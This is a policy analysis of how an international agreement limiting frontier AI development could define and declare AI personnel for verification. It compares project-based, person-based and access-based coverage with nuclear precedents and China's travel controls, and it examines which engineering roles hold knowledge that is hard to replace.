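# Who Should Count as Frontier AI Personnel Under an International Agreement

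## What would a list of AI personnel be for?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, which a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train at great expense. Some researchers want governments to limit or halt the development of these systems by international agreement, much as they have limited nuclear and chemical weapons. Such an agreement would need verification, which Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, defines as the process of confirming whether actors comply with agreed rules. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with hardware. Inspectors would count the specialised chips that AI development needs and check what those chips are doing. A smaller part of the literature is about people. States could declare the individuals able to build frontier models, so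 that inspectors can interview them and notice if any are working on a hidden project. No agreement in force requires such a list, and the closest drafts don't specify who would be on it.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, or "weights", which a training program adjusts automatically as it works through data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists three basic inputs: data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the chips that do the calculations). It adds that all three depend on human capital, because people still do or guide the work of providing them.

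That work falls into several kinds of job. Data teams collect text, code and images and filter out what is useless or harmful. Pretraining teams then run the first and usually broadest stage of training, in which the model learns from the whole dataset, typically by predicting what comes next in a passage. Post-training teams shape the model's behaviour and skills with smaller sets of examples and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that earn a high score. Infrastructure staff support both stages. Engineers spread the calculation across many chips and keep it going when some of them fail, while technicians install, cool and repair the machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes large-scale computing for AI as thousands of chips working for several months. Evaluation staff test what the model can do and whether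 it is safe to release.

The boundaries between these stages shift as techniques change, but they are firm enough that a person can be expert in one stage and know almost nothing about the next. This matters a good deal in deciding whom to list.

### What a declaration is

In arms control, a declaration is a state's own report of what an agreement limits. Nearly every state has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how compliance is verified. States declare the amount and location of all nuclear material in their territory. International inspectors then check these declarations by measuring material on site, confirming the layout of facilities and monitoring them.

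The practice is older than nuclear weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave each other inventories of their capital ships and the ships' tonnage. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley whose position is that powerful AI, built under current conditions, would most likely kill everyone. Their draft agreement would prohibit AI training above a fixed amount of computation, and it also relies on inventories, in this case of chips. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of every chip cluster above a small size, giving location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90 days.

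The draft has no equivalent register of people. One reason may be that people are harder to describe. An inspector can identify a chip by looking at it, and its relevance to the agreement follows from its specifications. A person's relevance depends on what they know how to do or what they have seen, and one does not imply the other.

### Know-how holders and witnesses

One purpose of a list is to track know-how holders, people whose skill would materially help a new or hidden project to train a frontier model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), includes an entry on tracking "relevant personnel", the hundreds to thousands of experts who can contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. States would take steps to confirm that these people are not working on covert national projects.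 The reasoning is that a secret project needs skilled staff, and if the necessary skills are rare, the people who have them will be missed when they leave their usual jobs.

The other purpose is to reach witnesses, meaning people who might notice a violation whether or not they could build a model themselves. Scher and Thiergart cover this separately, under human intelligence. They write that spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities can all add confidence that nobody is secretly developing AI, building a data centre or producing chips.

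A technician who replaces failed machines in a data centre may well notice a hall full of chips that the state has left out of its register, or machines running at full load that the operator has reported as switched off. But the technician probably could not choose a training dataset or work out why a pretraining run has gone wrong. A hidden project would need technicians, but it could recruit them from the ordinary data centre industry. Lists built around model development tend to omit such people. Baker and colleagues counted the names that developers publish with their models and found 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4. They warn that such counts probably leave out data centre construction and maintenance staff, employees of suppliers, and product staff, any of whom could blow the whistle on certain violations. OpenAI thanks Microsoft's cloud division in its paper for help with infrastructure,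 which suggests to them that that division's staff are not among the named contributors.

Someone who led pretraining at a frontier company and left a year ago to teach would be nearly useless as a witness, because they have not been inside a training facility since and can't say what is going on there now. But they could be very valuable to a hidden project. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. A person who has watched ideas fail at full scale could help a new team avoid repeating some of those failures and wasting scarce chips on them.

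Many people are both know-how holders and witnesses, such as an engineer now working on a pretraining run. But a rule that covers only current employees of declared projects will miss a former pretraining lead who still has the know-how, and one that covers only people with rare skills will miss a technician who could be a witness. The two groups also need different treatment. Keeping track of know-how holders means knowing where they work for years after they leave a developer. Witnesses need a safe way to talk to inspectors while they can still see what the developer is doing.

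### What the main proposals provide for

Baker and colleagues are mainly interested in AI personnel as witnesses. They describe six layers of verification, three of them technical and three reliant on the large workforce behind AI development. The premise of the personnel layers is that large groups find it hard to collude without somebody disclosing or leaking the truth.

Whistleblower programmes are the most developed of the three personnel mechanisms that Baker and colleagues describe. Employees could confidentially review some of their employer's claims to inspectors, so that they could recognise false ones. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make them harder to silence. Anonymous reporting channels and financial rewards could encourage them to speak. The second mechanism, interviews, can work even on people who do not want to reveal anything, because interviewees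 who have agreed on a false story may struggle to tell it convincingly. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed scope to protect secrets, and they decline to recommend work on better lie detectors because of the potential for abuse. The third mechanism is intelligence gathering by national agencies through human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations, which does not need the suspected state's cooperation.

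Whistleblowing and interviews depend on what people have seen, and very little on their skill in training models. One interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because such a change needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. Those people would make excellent witnesses to tampering, even though few of them could train a language model.

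The MIRI draft, by contrast, focuses on know-how holders. Article IX, on verifying a ban on certain research, proposes interviews with researchers who used to work on the restricted topics and with others who "are presently working in adjacent areas". The United States and China would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state could sit in to guard against misconduct. The article also proposes monitoring the employment status of both groups and placing auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. As a precedent for the employment monitoring, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work and in touch with foreign scientists, so that they would be less likely to spread what they knew.

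Article X, which protects whistleblowers, covers witnesses. It extends to employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. This broad definition is workable because people come under Article X by coming forward, so nobody has to list them in advance.

Neither Baker and colleagues nor the MIRI draft defines a roster by role or seniority. Baker and colleagues count contributors only to show how many people a violation might involve, and they note that developers do not define "contributor" consistently. Article IX of the MIRI draft does not specify job titles, a minimum length of service or a date after which past work stops counting. Read literally, it treats a former intern and a former head of pretraining alike if both worked on a restricted topic. The word "adjacent"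 is even vaguer, because Scher and colleagues let the parties define the adjacent areas, and a state with something to hide would have good reason to define them narrowly. The vagueness may be deliberate, since the article presents all of these measures as options for a technical body to develop.

Scher's 2026 paper comes somewhat closer to a list. Its "high-risk researchers" are people who are relatively likely to do important prohibited research, for instance because their legitimate work resembles it or because they have the expertise and resources. Scher expects that an agreement would require these people, and similar organisations, to declare themselves to the verification authorities and accept monitoring. This would shift some of the duty from the state to the individual. The paper does not settle who qualifies, since Scher deliberately takes no position on which research an agreement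 should prohibit. The estimates he cites for the relevant population range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is counted.

### The people a state leaves out

The obvious difficulty with any list is that it may leave people out. Harack and colleagues trace this to an asymmetry in what a state can prove. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one is much harder. Similarly, a government might give a credible account of what a declared team does and still have no good way to show that a second team does not exist. Strict controls on the declared team, such as travel limits or a ban on outside employment, do not solve this problem, because the government would still have to prove that these are the only people who could break the agreement.

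Access to the declared staff has its own weakness, because the state decides who they are. It can keep anyone who has seen a violation away from inspectors, give sensitive jobs only to loyal people, or privately threaten potential whistleblowers and their families. Harack and colleagues argue that even if each member of a designated group regularly traveled, separately, to a neutral facility where they could speak without fear, the state could hide the forbidden work from everyone in the group. They conclude that whistleblower systems can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but assume that such systems will not work for militaries or for secret government projects, which are the first threat Scher lists.

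Harack and colleagues also supply much of the reply. They observe that verification usually starts from declared objects, sites, processes and people, because declarations are limited in number and each makes a concrete claim about the world. Inspectors need to find only one discrepancy, rather than uncover an entire hidden programme. Suppose a state declares that a certain researcher now teaches at a university, and an intelligence agency or a former colleague then places that researcher at a closed military site. The state would have to explain the discrepancy, whereas without the declaration, others would have learned only that a researcher had changed jobs.

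Nuclear inspectors have worked this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear declarations, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work, according to Baker and colleagues. Scher and colleagues give the example of North Korea, where intelligence from member states led the agency to demand a special inspection over undeclared plutonium production. But Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a government may withhold what it knows because sharing it could expose how the information was obtained.

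This reply is stronger for know-how holders than for witnesses. An experienced model developer has usually left traces, such as papers, a place on a contributor list (the names and roles published with a model) and colleagues who remember them, so outsiders have some chance of noticing that a name is missing. They would have no such chance with people whom a state had trained in secret from the start. Witnesses are often obscure, and nobody abroad is likely to notice that a maintenance technician has disappeared from a register. A register would mainly let inspectors choose whom to interview, instead of accepting whomever the state puts forward. Even a complete and accurate one would not make the people on it more willing to talk.

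Researchers disagree about how much verification can rely on personnel mechanisms. Baker and colleagues treat each mechanism as a layer that could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented, but they call its effectiveness unclear and expect it to weaken as AI takes over engineering work. MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 verification report puts chip tracking first, describes whistleblower programmes as additional verification and mentions prearranged interviews with insiders only in a footnote. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

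If a declaration is valuable because someone might be able to contradict it, the details in each entry matter as much as the number of entries. A bare headcount, such as 400 pretraining staff, is very hard for an outsider to dispute. A name listed with an employer and a place of work is much easier to check, but also much more sensitive to hand over.

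## Should coverage follow the project or the person?

An agreement can define frontier AI personnel by project or by person. A project-based definition covers people who work on AI development that a state must declare, usually because its computation passes a threshold. A person-based definition covers people for their skills or past work, wherever they are now. The two would produce similar lists on the day an agreement takes effect, since most people able to train a frontier model probably work for a company that is training one. The lists would diverge as people changed jobs, or almost at once if the agreement also shut down the largest projects.

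### How a project rule works

The MIRI draft agreement has the kind of trigger that a project rule needs. Scher and colleagues set thresholds for the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, in a training run. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run before it starts, and US and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the facility must approve it in writing. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits training unless the agreement's technical body authorises an exception, for instance for medical technology.

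A run of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 Nvidia H100 chips about a week. The upper threshold is a hundred times higher but still low by the industry's standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025.

The report on each run must include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. It doesn't have to name anyone, although the technical body can ask for more documents, and a staff list would be easy to add. The developer would draw up the list, because it knows who is working on the run, and its government would pass it on. An inspector already in the building could then compare the list with door records and with the accounts that submit jobs to the chips. If someone had been editing the training code for weeks and was not on the list, the developer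 would have to explain why. A project rule is attractive mainly because it ties each name to a place and a period, so inspectors know where to look and what to compare.

The weakness of a strict project rule is that people drop off the list when they leave the project or when it closes. If states adopted the MIRI thresholds, every run above 10^24 FLOP would have to stop, and the teams behind those runs would no longer belong to any declared project. They would leave the list just when their skills became most useful to anyone planning a secret project. The people still on it would be those doing permitted, medium-sized runs, many of whom may never have worked near the frontier. An agreement that monitored frontier projects without stopping them would still lose a team whenever a company cancelled a project or went bankrupt.

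A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the people training it would be in projects too small to report. The draft tries to prevent this by banning the research that produces such reductions. It also allows the head of the technical body to change thresholds immediately in urgent cases, though the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China agree to keep it. But if a threshold were lowered, a state would have to identify the staff of projects it had never needed to record.

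### Activities and places: the Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with a rule of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Model Additional Protocol, is a template for agreements that widen what a state must tell the agency. Under Article 2.a(i), the state must give a general description and the location of research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that does not involve nuclear material. The fuel cycle is the chain of processes from converting uranium to handling spent fuel. The duty applies wherever the work takes place and whoever does it, provided the work is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state.

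The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) confirms that the unit for these declarations is the programme or project. An entry gives the project's title, number and objectives, along with the name and address of the organisation doing the work. The address has to be precise enough for inspectors to give unambiguous notice of a visit. One sample entry, for a fictional country called Ruritania, says that Ruritanian specialists are taking part in a study in another country but does not name them.

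Only Article 2.b(ii) deals with individuals. If the agency thinks a location outside a declared site may be functionally related to that site, it can ask the state for "the identity of the person or entity" carrying out the activities there. The state must make every reasonable effort to answer. The words "or entity" suggest that a company's name would often be enough.

Coverage ends with the project, as a project rule implies. A state updates its declarations by 15 May each year, and under the guidelines, research that stopped during the previous year should be "reported one last time". After that, the project no longer appears in the declarations, and Article 2.a(i) does not require the state to say where the staff have gone.

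This may be reasonable for nuclear research, because the wider system relies on accounting for nuclear material, and a skilled physicist cannot build a weapon without it. Similarly, if inspectors could find every large cluster of AI chips, a dispersed team of experts would have nothing to train a model on, and there would be little need to track them. The case for keeping former staff on a list therefore depends on how confident states are in chip tracking. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could undermine the consolidation of its own chips, and they rely on intelligence gathering and special inspections for further assurance.

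Anyone copying the protocol's wording for AI would have to change how it treats private research. Where the state is not involved, Article 2.b(i) requires only "every reasonable effort" to report the work, and only in three sensitive areas, such as enrichment. Private companies do most frontier AI development, so under the same rule the weaker duty would apply to the most important projects. Licensing could solve this. The guidelines count it as state involvement, so a government that licensed large training runs would have to make the fuller declaration for all of them.

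The protocol also excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", so a state could avoid reporting a project by calling it basic. Under the guidelines, a state should report research if its success would lead to a direct application related to one of the listed nuclear processes, whatever the department is called. A similar test would help with AI, but it would be harder to apply because a training method developed for a medical model may also improve a general one.

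### People past and present: Resolution 1441

The Security Council chose very different wording for Iraq in Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002. Paragraph 7, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), gives inspectors the right to obtain from Iraq the names of all personnel "currently and formerly associated" with its chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes and the related research, development and production facilities.

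The wording here is broad. "All" means there is no minimum level of seniority or skill. "Associated" is broader than "employed" and could include a consultant or a supplier's engineer. Because the paragraph mentions facilities as well as programmes, it plausibly covers guards and maintenance workers too. "Formerly" has no time limit, so people remain covered indefinitely after they leave.

The wording still depends on a programme, so it would not cover a gifted Iraqi chemist who had never worked on weapons. In that sense the definition is project-based. But it becomes person-based because it continues to cover people for their past work after they leave the programme, whatever they are doing now.

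Paragraph 5 of the resolution let inspectors interview any official or other person they chose, whether or not that person was on the list. They could hold the interviews in private, inside or outside Iraq, and exclude Iraqi government observers. An AI agreement could also separate listing from interviewing. A fairly narrow list would help inspectors keep track of people who have the know-how, and a broad right to interview would let them reach witnesses who were not on it.

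States negotiating as equals would probably not accept the rest of the wording. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind a state without that state's consent, and it had just found Iraq in material breach of earlier resolutions. An additional protocol, by contrast, requires a state's agreement. The words "all" and "associated" are also so broad that an honest government could hardly be sure its list was complete, and a suspicious one could nearly always find a name missing from another government's list. An agreement meant to last needs terms narrow enough that an omission is good evidence of cheating.

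### China's travel controls

China appears to have had a person-based list of AI specialists since the first half of 2026, for its own purposes. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun requiring leading AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before they go abroad. The restrictions reportedly apply to people who do advanced AI work and whom the authorities consider strategically important. Whether they work on a particular training project does not seem to matter.

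Little is known about how officials choose whom to restrict. According to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), the group includes startup founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear whether they are selected by seniority or role. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* adds that nobody outside knows how far the measures extend within the industry. Employers seem to be closely involved. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes researchers handing their passports to their companies, on the grounds that their work could expose them to state or commercial secrets. Some firms present this as company policy and others as government guidance. Employers that collect passports may well supply the names too, although none of these accounts confirms it.

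In September the controls were extended to some relatives. Spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives now need approval even for short trips, 黃 reports in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), citing Bloomberg. This is not a blanket travel ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), covering the same story, cites two sources who said agencies had told several specialists about the family rule, and reports that Beijing plans to add more people over time. 정's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026) describes the controls as part of an older practice that already applied to university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies.

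Most of these reports are based on Bloomberg's, which relies on anonymous sources, so coverage in several languages adds little evidence to the original. None of the reports cites a published list, a written criterion or an official count.

China's new exit rules are public and separate from the unpublished controls. The State Council, China's cabinet, released them in July, and they took effect on 15 September. Citizens who violate regulations on technology imports and exports can face a ban on leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). People who break the law abroad can face a ban of between six months and three years after they return. Because these rules apply to conduct, they would not restrict an engineer with a spotless record, who could still need permission to travel under the unpublished controls.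 This distinction may be less clear in practice, since Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that the authorities can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

If the reporting is right, a government can identify important people inside private AI companies and put them under control within a year, which answers one doubt about person-based lists. It does not help much with verification, because China's list has to satisfy only China. Outsiders have no way to test whether someone is "strategically important", so a foreign inspector could never show that a missing name should have been on the list. A state declaring its experts to a rival also has reason to leave off doubtful names, whereas an official trying to keep talent at home will add them.

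The extension to relatives also shows how coverage can drift from its purpose. A spouse who knows nothing about training models is not a know-how holder and usually not a witness either. Including a spouse probably serves to give the authorities leverage over someone else, which is one of the dangers of being named at all.

### Covering whoever has access

A third approach is to cover anyone with certain permissions on a developer's systems: the right to copy a model's weights, to change the training code, or to run jobs on a large amount of computing power. Some existing practices are similar. Scher and colleagues point to the American rule on "deemed exports", which requires a company to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign person, as if it were shipping the technology abroad. The reported reason for collecting Chinese researchers' passports also concerns access,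 in this case to secrets they might learn through their work.

Access-based coverage requires no judgment about skill or importance. The developer would take the names from the system that already controls who can open which files. Coverage would begin when the developer grants a person access and end when it withdraws that access. An inspector could compare the current permissions with the declared names, then check the logs for accounts that belong to nobody on the list.

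Someone has to decide how much compute counts as "large". The MIRI draft's chip register starts at clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. That threshold is sensible for tracking chips, but a list of everyone who can use such a cluster would include many university groups. A better rule for people might cover anyone able to reserve enough computing power to cross the 10^24 FLOP threshold in a few months. If 16 chips need a week for 10^22 FLOP, then 10^24 FLOP would take about 125 chips running at full speed for three months, or, more realistically, about 250 at half speed.

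However, access is a poor guide to know-how. System administrators and security staff often have broad permissions but could not train a model, though they might make good witnesses. A research director may decide what the team tries next without having opened the code in a year. A state that wanted to hide people could give credentials to one listed engineer and have ten unlisted colleagues direct that engineer's work. AI agents can also hold credentials, which complicates any count of people. Permission to copy weights is irrelevant if the developer has released them publicly, so that trigger would have to apply only to unreleased models.

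Nor does access-based coverage solve the problem of people who leave. An engineer who resigns loses the permissions that afternoon and keeps the know-how.

### Look-back periods

The obvious fix is to keep people on the list for some time after they leave covered work. The choice between project and person is then partly a choice of how long this look-back period lasts, from zero, where coverage strictly follows the project, to unlimited, where it resembles Resolution 1441. No look-back period would cover people who gained their skill without ever joining a covered project, so an agreement would need some direct test of experience to include them.

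The names would come from the project's own declarations. Under the nuclear practice, a closed project is reported "one last time", and a similar final entry could mark the start of the coverage period. It could list the project's staff and their next employers, and the state could update those details each year until the period ended. Inspectors could compare each update with the earlier list and ask to meet a few of the people on it. Disputes would mostly be about facts, such as whether someone worked on a certain run and when they left, and these are easier to settle than disputes about who is talented.

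A look-back also has to cover work done before the agreement takes effect. Otherwise a company could dismiss its pretraining team the week before, and none of its members would be covered. The Iraqi wording ("formerly") and the MIRI draft's rule on former researchers both avoid this because neither sets a starting date. States could be more precise by agreeing on a list of past models and declaring who worked on each. Scher and colleagues put the number of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. There will be more by now, but probably still few enough to list. For some of them, outsiders could check the declared names against published contributor lists.

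The argument for covering people for only a short period after they leave is that their know-how becomes outdated. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a team using five-year-old methods would need more than 200 times as much computation as its rivals to reach the same capability, so a person who left five years ago would seem to have little to offer.

But that assumes the field keeps moving. Under the MIRI draft, which bans the research as well as the large training runs, the methods in use just before the halt would remain the best available. Former staff would forget some details, but a secret project would have nobody more up to date to recruit. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might need to last for decades, in which case a five-year look-back would release the most knowledgeable people with most of the halt still to run. An agreement that stops developers therefore needs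 a long or renewable look-back, while a fairly short one is enough if developers can carry on under supervision. The stricter agreement would place a much heavier burden on people who may have left AI for good.

### Privacy, checking and relabelling

A strict project rule protects privacy best. The Additional Protocol shows that a state can make such a declaration without names, and even with names it would reveal only where people currently work. A look-back adds a few facts about each person, but the collection continues for years. A skills-based list is more intrusive, since a government would have to assess people who have never worked on a covered project, and they could not get off the list by changing jobs. Access records are also intrusive, because detailed logs can show what each person works on from hour to hour. Companies would object to that at least as strongly as their staff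 would.

Scher and colleagues have a partial answer for sensitive material. Their draft lets inspectors review training code and data at the facility but not take data away. A developer could show its staff list on the same terms. This would work for current staff, whom inspectors can check on the spot, but not for a look-back, which depends on somebody outside the facility keeping the names and noticing years later that one has vanished.

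A state can evade a project rule by relabelling its work, either splitting a large run into several small ones or presenting a general model as a medical one to qualify for an exception. The MIRI draft limits run-splitting by defining a training run broadly and by setting a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. A rule based on job titles would be even weaker, because a company can change titles quickly. Past work is much harder to relabel, especially where a contributor list is already public.

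For know-how holders, the most workable rule considered here is to cover people by project, with a look-back that includes past projects. Access records would be more useful for checking the state's declared list than for replacing it, since they could reveal active accounts belonging to undeclared people. For skilled people who have never worked on a covered project, states could follow Article 2.b(ii) and let inspectors ask about a particular person when they have a reason to. Some experts would remain off the list, but governments would not have to rank everyone in the field.

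## Which engineering roles hold know-how that is hard to replace?

Besides a look-back period, inspectors need a rule for which of a project's staff to list. A frontier developer employs lawyers and product managers as well as training-run designers, and following all of them for years would be expensive and mostly pointless. Inspectors tracking know-how would want to follow the people whose skills a hidden project could not easily find or teach. How hard those skills are to replace depends on how much of each job is written down and how long a competent outsider would need to learn the rest.

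### Tacit knowledge and nuclear weapons

The best-known study of this problem, MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), argues that developing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but documents do not fully convey. Riding a bicycle is an example, since most people who can do it would struggle to explain how. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, drawing on the same two researchers, defines explicit knowledge as information that someone can put into words or symbols, and can therefore copy and send to a stranger.

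The evidence is largely historical. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected producing plutonium or enriched uranium to be hard and designing the bomb to be easy. The laboratory at Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. With Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists set out simply to copy it, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Much of the delay came from producing plutonium in a devastated country, but the designers also had to develop the practical skills themselves.

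Britain also took longer than the original project to build a bomb, even though several British scientists had worked on the American one. This complicates the task of drawing up a list of experts, because it suggests that a few veterans don't know everything a whole programme requires, and that a rival who recruits two or three of them gains less than feared.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that a society can lose such skill. If weapons design stopped and the last designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original process of invention. In the mid-1990s they estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling. These designers insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. MacKenzie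 and Spinardi acknowledge that their findings don't rule out people building a crude device fairly quickly if they are willing to take short cuts.

### How well the theory fits AI

Much of what AI companies keep secret is explicit knowledge rather than tacit skill. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, does not disclose the model's architecture, hardware, training computation, dataset construction or training method. An engineer who knew these details could write down many of them in an afternoon and leak them in a single message without changing jobs. Tacit skill usually takes months of working alongside other people to pass on. Using a personnel list to track where people work is therefore a much better defence against the spread of tacit skill than against leaks.

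AI teams can also practise more easily than bomb designers could, because they can train a small model at modest cost and quickly see whether an idea works. They can learn from complete public examples too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a family of six language models. The team released 380 intermediate copies of the models, logs from 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code for each stage. A newcomer can run that code and compare the results with the logs at every step, which no Soviet designer could do with Fuchs's sketch.

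These examples are already large enough to matter for an agreement. The largest K2 model has about 24 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) active at a time and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 2 × 10^24 operations (FLOP), twice the ceiling in the MIRI draft agreement.

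So the theory fits AI only in part. If large runs stopped for twenty years, people would forget much about how to manage them, but the code, logs and finished models would survive on many computers. The remaining tacit knowledge is mostly the judgement people need when a run is larger or stranger than anything in the public record. Roles differ widely in how much of that judgement they require.

### How developers divide the work

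Contributor lists roughly show which roles are involved. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) has separate headings for pretraining data, architecture, pretraining software, pretraining, infrastructure, and evaluation, safety and release, with nearly 70 people under pretraining data alone. Some lists also include many people outside engineering. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) credits the company's lawyers and the people who wrote the blog post, so an inspector would learn more from its headings than from the total number of names.

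Roles overlap much more in small teams. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the K2 team, lists five of its eight training and infrastructure contributors under pretraining data as well, and lists two people under four headings each. A hidden project would probably be organised more like this team than like NVIDIA, because small teams are easier to keep secret. People who can do several of these jobs would be especially useful to such a project.

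A heading still gives little information about what somebody can do. The contributions page of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training project, is more informative because it describes tasks. One person checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data, another built practice problems and the code to mark them, and a third adapted the training software. If a state had to declare staff by role, task descriptions like these would be harder to fudge than job titles.

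### Pretraining and scaling

Pretraining staff choose a model's size, its mix of training data and its learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. They can't test these choices at full size because one full run may occupy thousands of chips for months. Instead, they train a series of small models and extrapolate from the pattern in the results.

The K2 team, for example, found that the best learning rate fell roughly with the inverse square root of the model's size:

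η ∝ N^(−1/2)

Here η is the learning rate and N is the number of active parameters. A model four times as large needs about half the learning rate. The team used 3 × 10^−4 for its 7-billion-parameter model and 1.5 × 10^−4 for its 32-billion-parameter model.

Anyone can copy that formula, but other decisions need more judgement. For its largest model, the team first planned to process 67 million tokens between updates to the model, close to the published figure for DeepSeek-V3. In small tests, halving this amount reduced the model's error on its training data by between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent. On data held back for checking, the error fell by about 1 per cent or less at two model sizes and rose very slightly at a third. The team chose the smaller figure. This was reasonable, but a less experienced team might have interpreted the same results differently, and would have discovered its mistake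 only after committing its chips.

OpenAI staff described this kind of uncertainty in a recorded conversation in April 2025 about training GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes with quotations, reports that work began about a year before the training run, with trial runs to reduce the risk. The team was surprised that different parts of the design improved at different rates as the model grew. During the run, staff watched for unexpected trends in very noisy measurements, and one speaker compared this to "reading tea leaves". They also made changes partway through that helped more than they expected.

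A team without such people could still train a respectable model by closely following a published recipe. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its largest Llama 3 model, describes a very stable run that needed no intervention to keep training on course. But a team that goes beyond the sizes others have documented may use most of its chip time on a bad setting before anyone is sure that something is wrong. Ordinary software experience is of limited help here, because a training program can produce a poor model without a single error message.

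### Training infrastructure

Infrastructure engineers have a hard job because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a fault in one can stop all the others. In figures that are now more than two years old, Meta reported 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Of these, 47 were planned. Meta traced about 78 per cent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

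Staff had to step in significantly only three times, because software dealt with the rest, and training made progress more than 90 per cent of the time. Infrastructure engineers may still be hard to replace, because people had to write that software, and it works best on failures they have seen before.

Failures that give no clear signal are harder to diagnose. A chip may return a wrong answer without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, cites Google's estimate that one occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company's system identified 38,236 failures with clear indicators and 5,948 without in three months. Engineers there took more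 than an hour and a half to diagnose one frozen job by hand, and finding the chips behind one case of silent corruption took over eight hours of stress tests.

The same symptom can also have different causes. Of 62 cases in which a large job tried to use memory it should not have touched, Wan and colleagues traced 41 to the developers' own code and 21 to the infrastructure. Staff also stopped jobs 9,582 times in those three months to change the code or the data. When a run fails just after such a change, the engineer has to work out whether the new code or a failing chip caused it, which requires some knowledge of machine learning as well as hardware.

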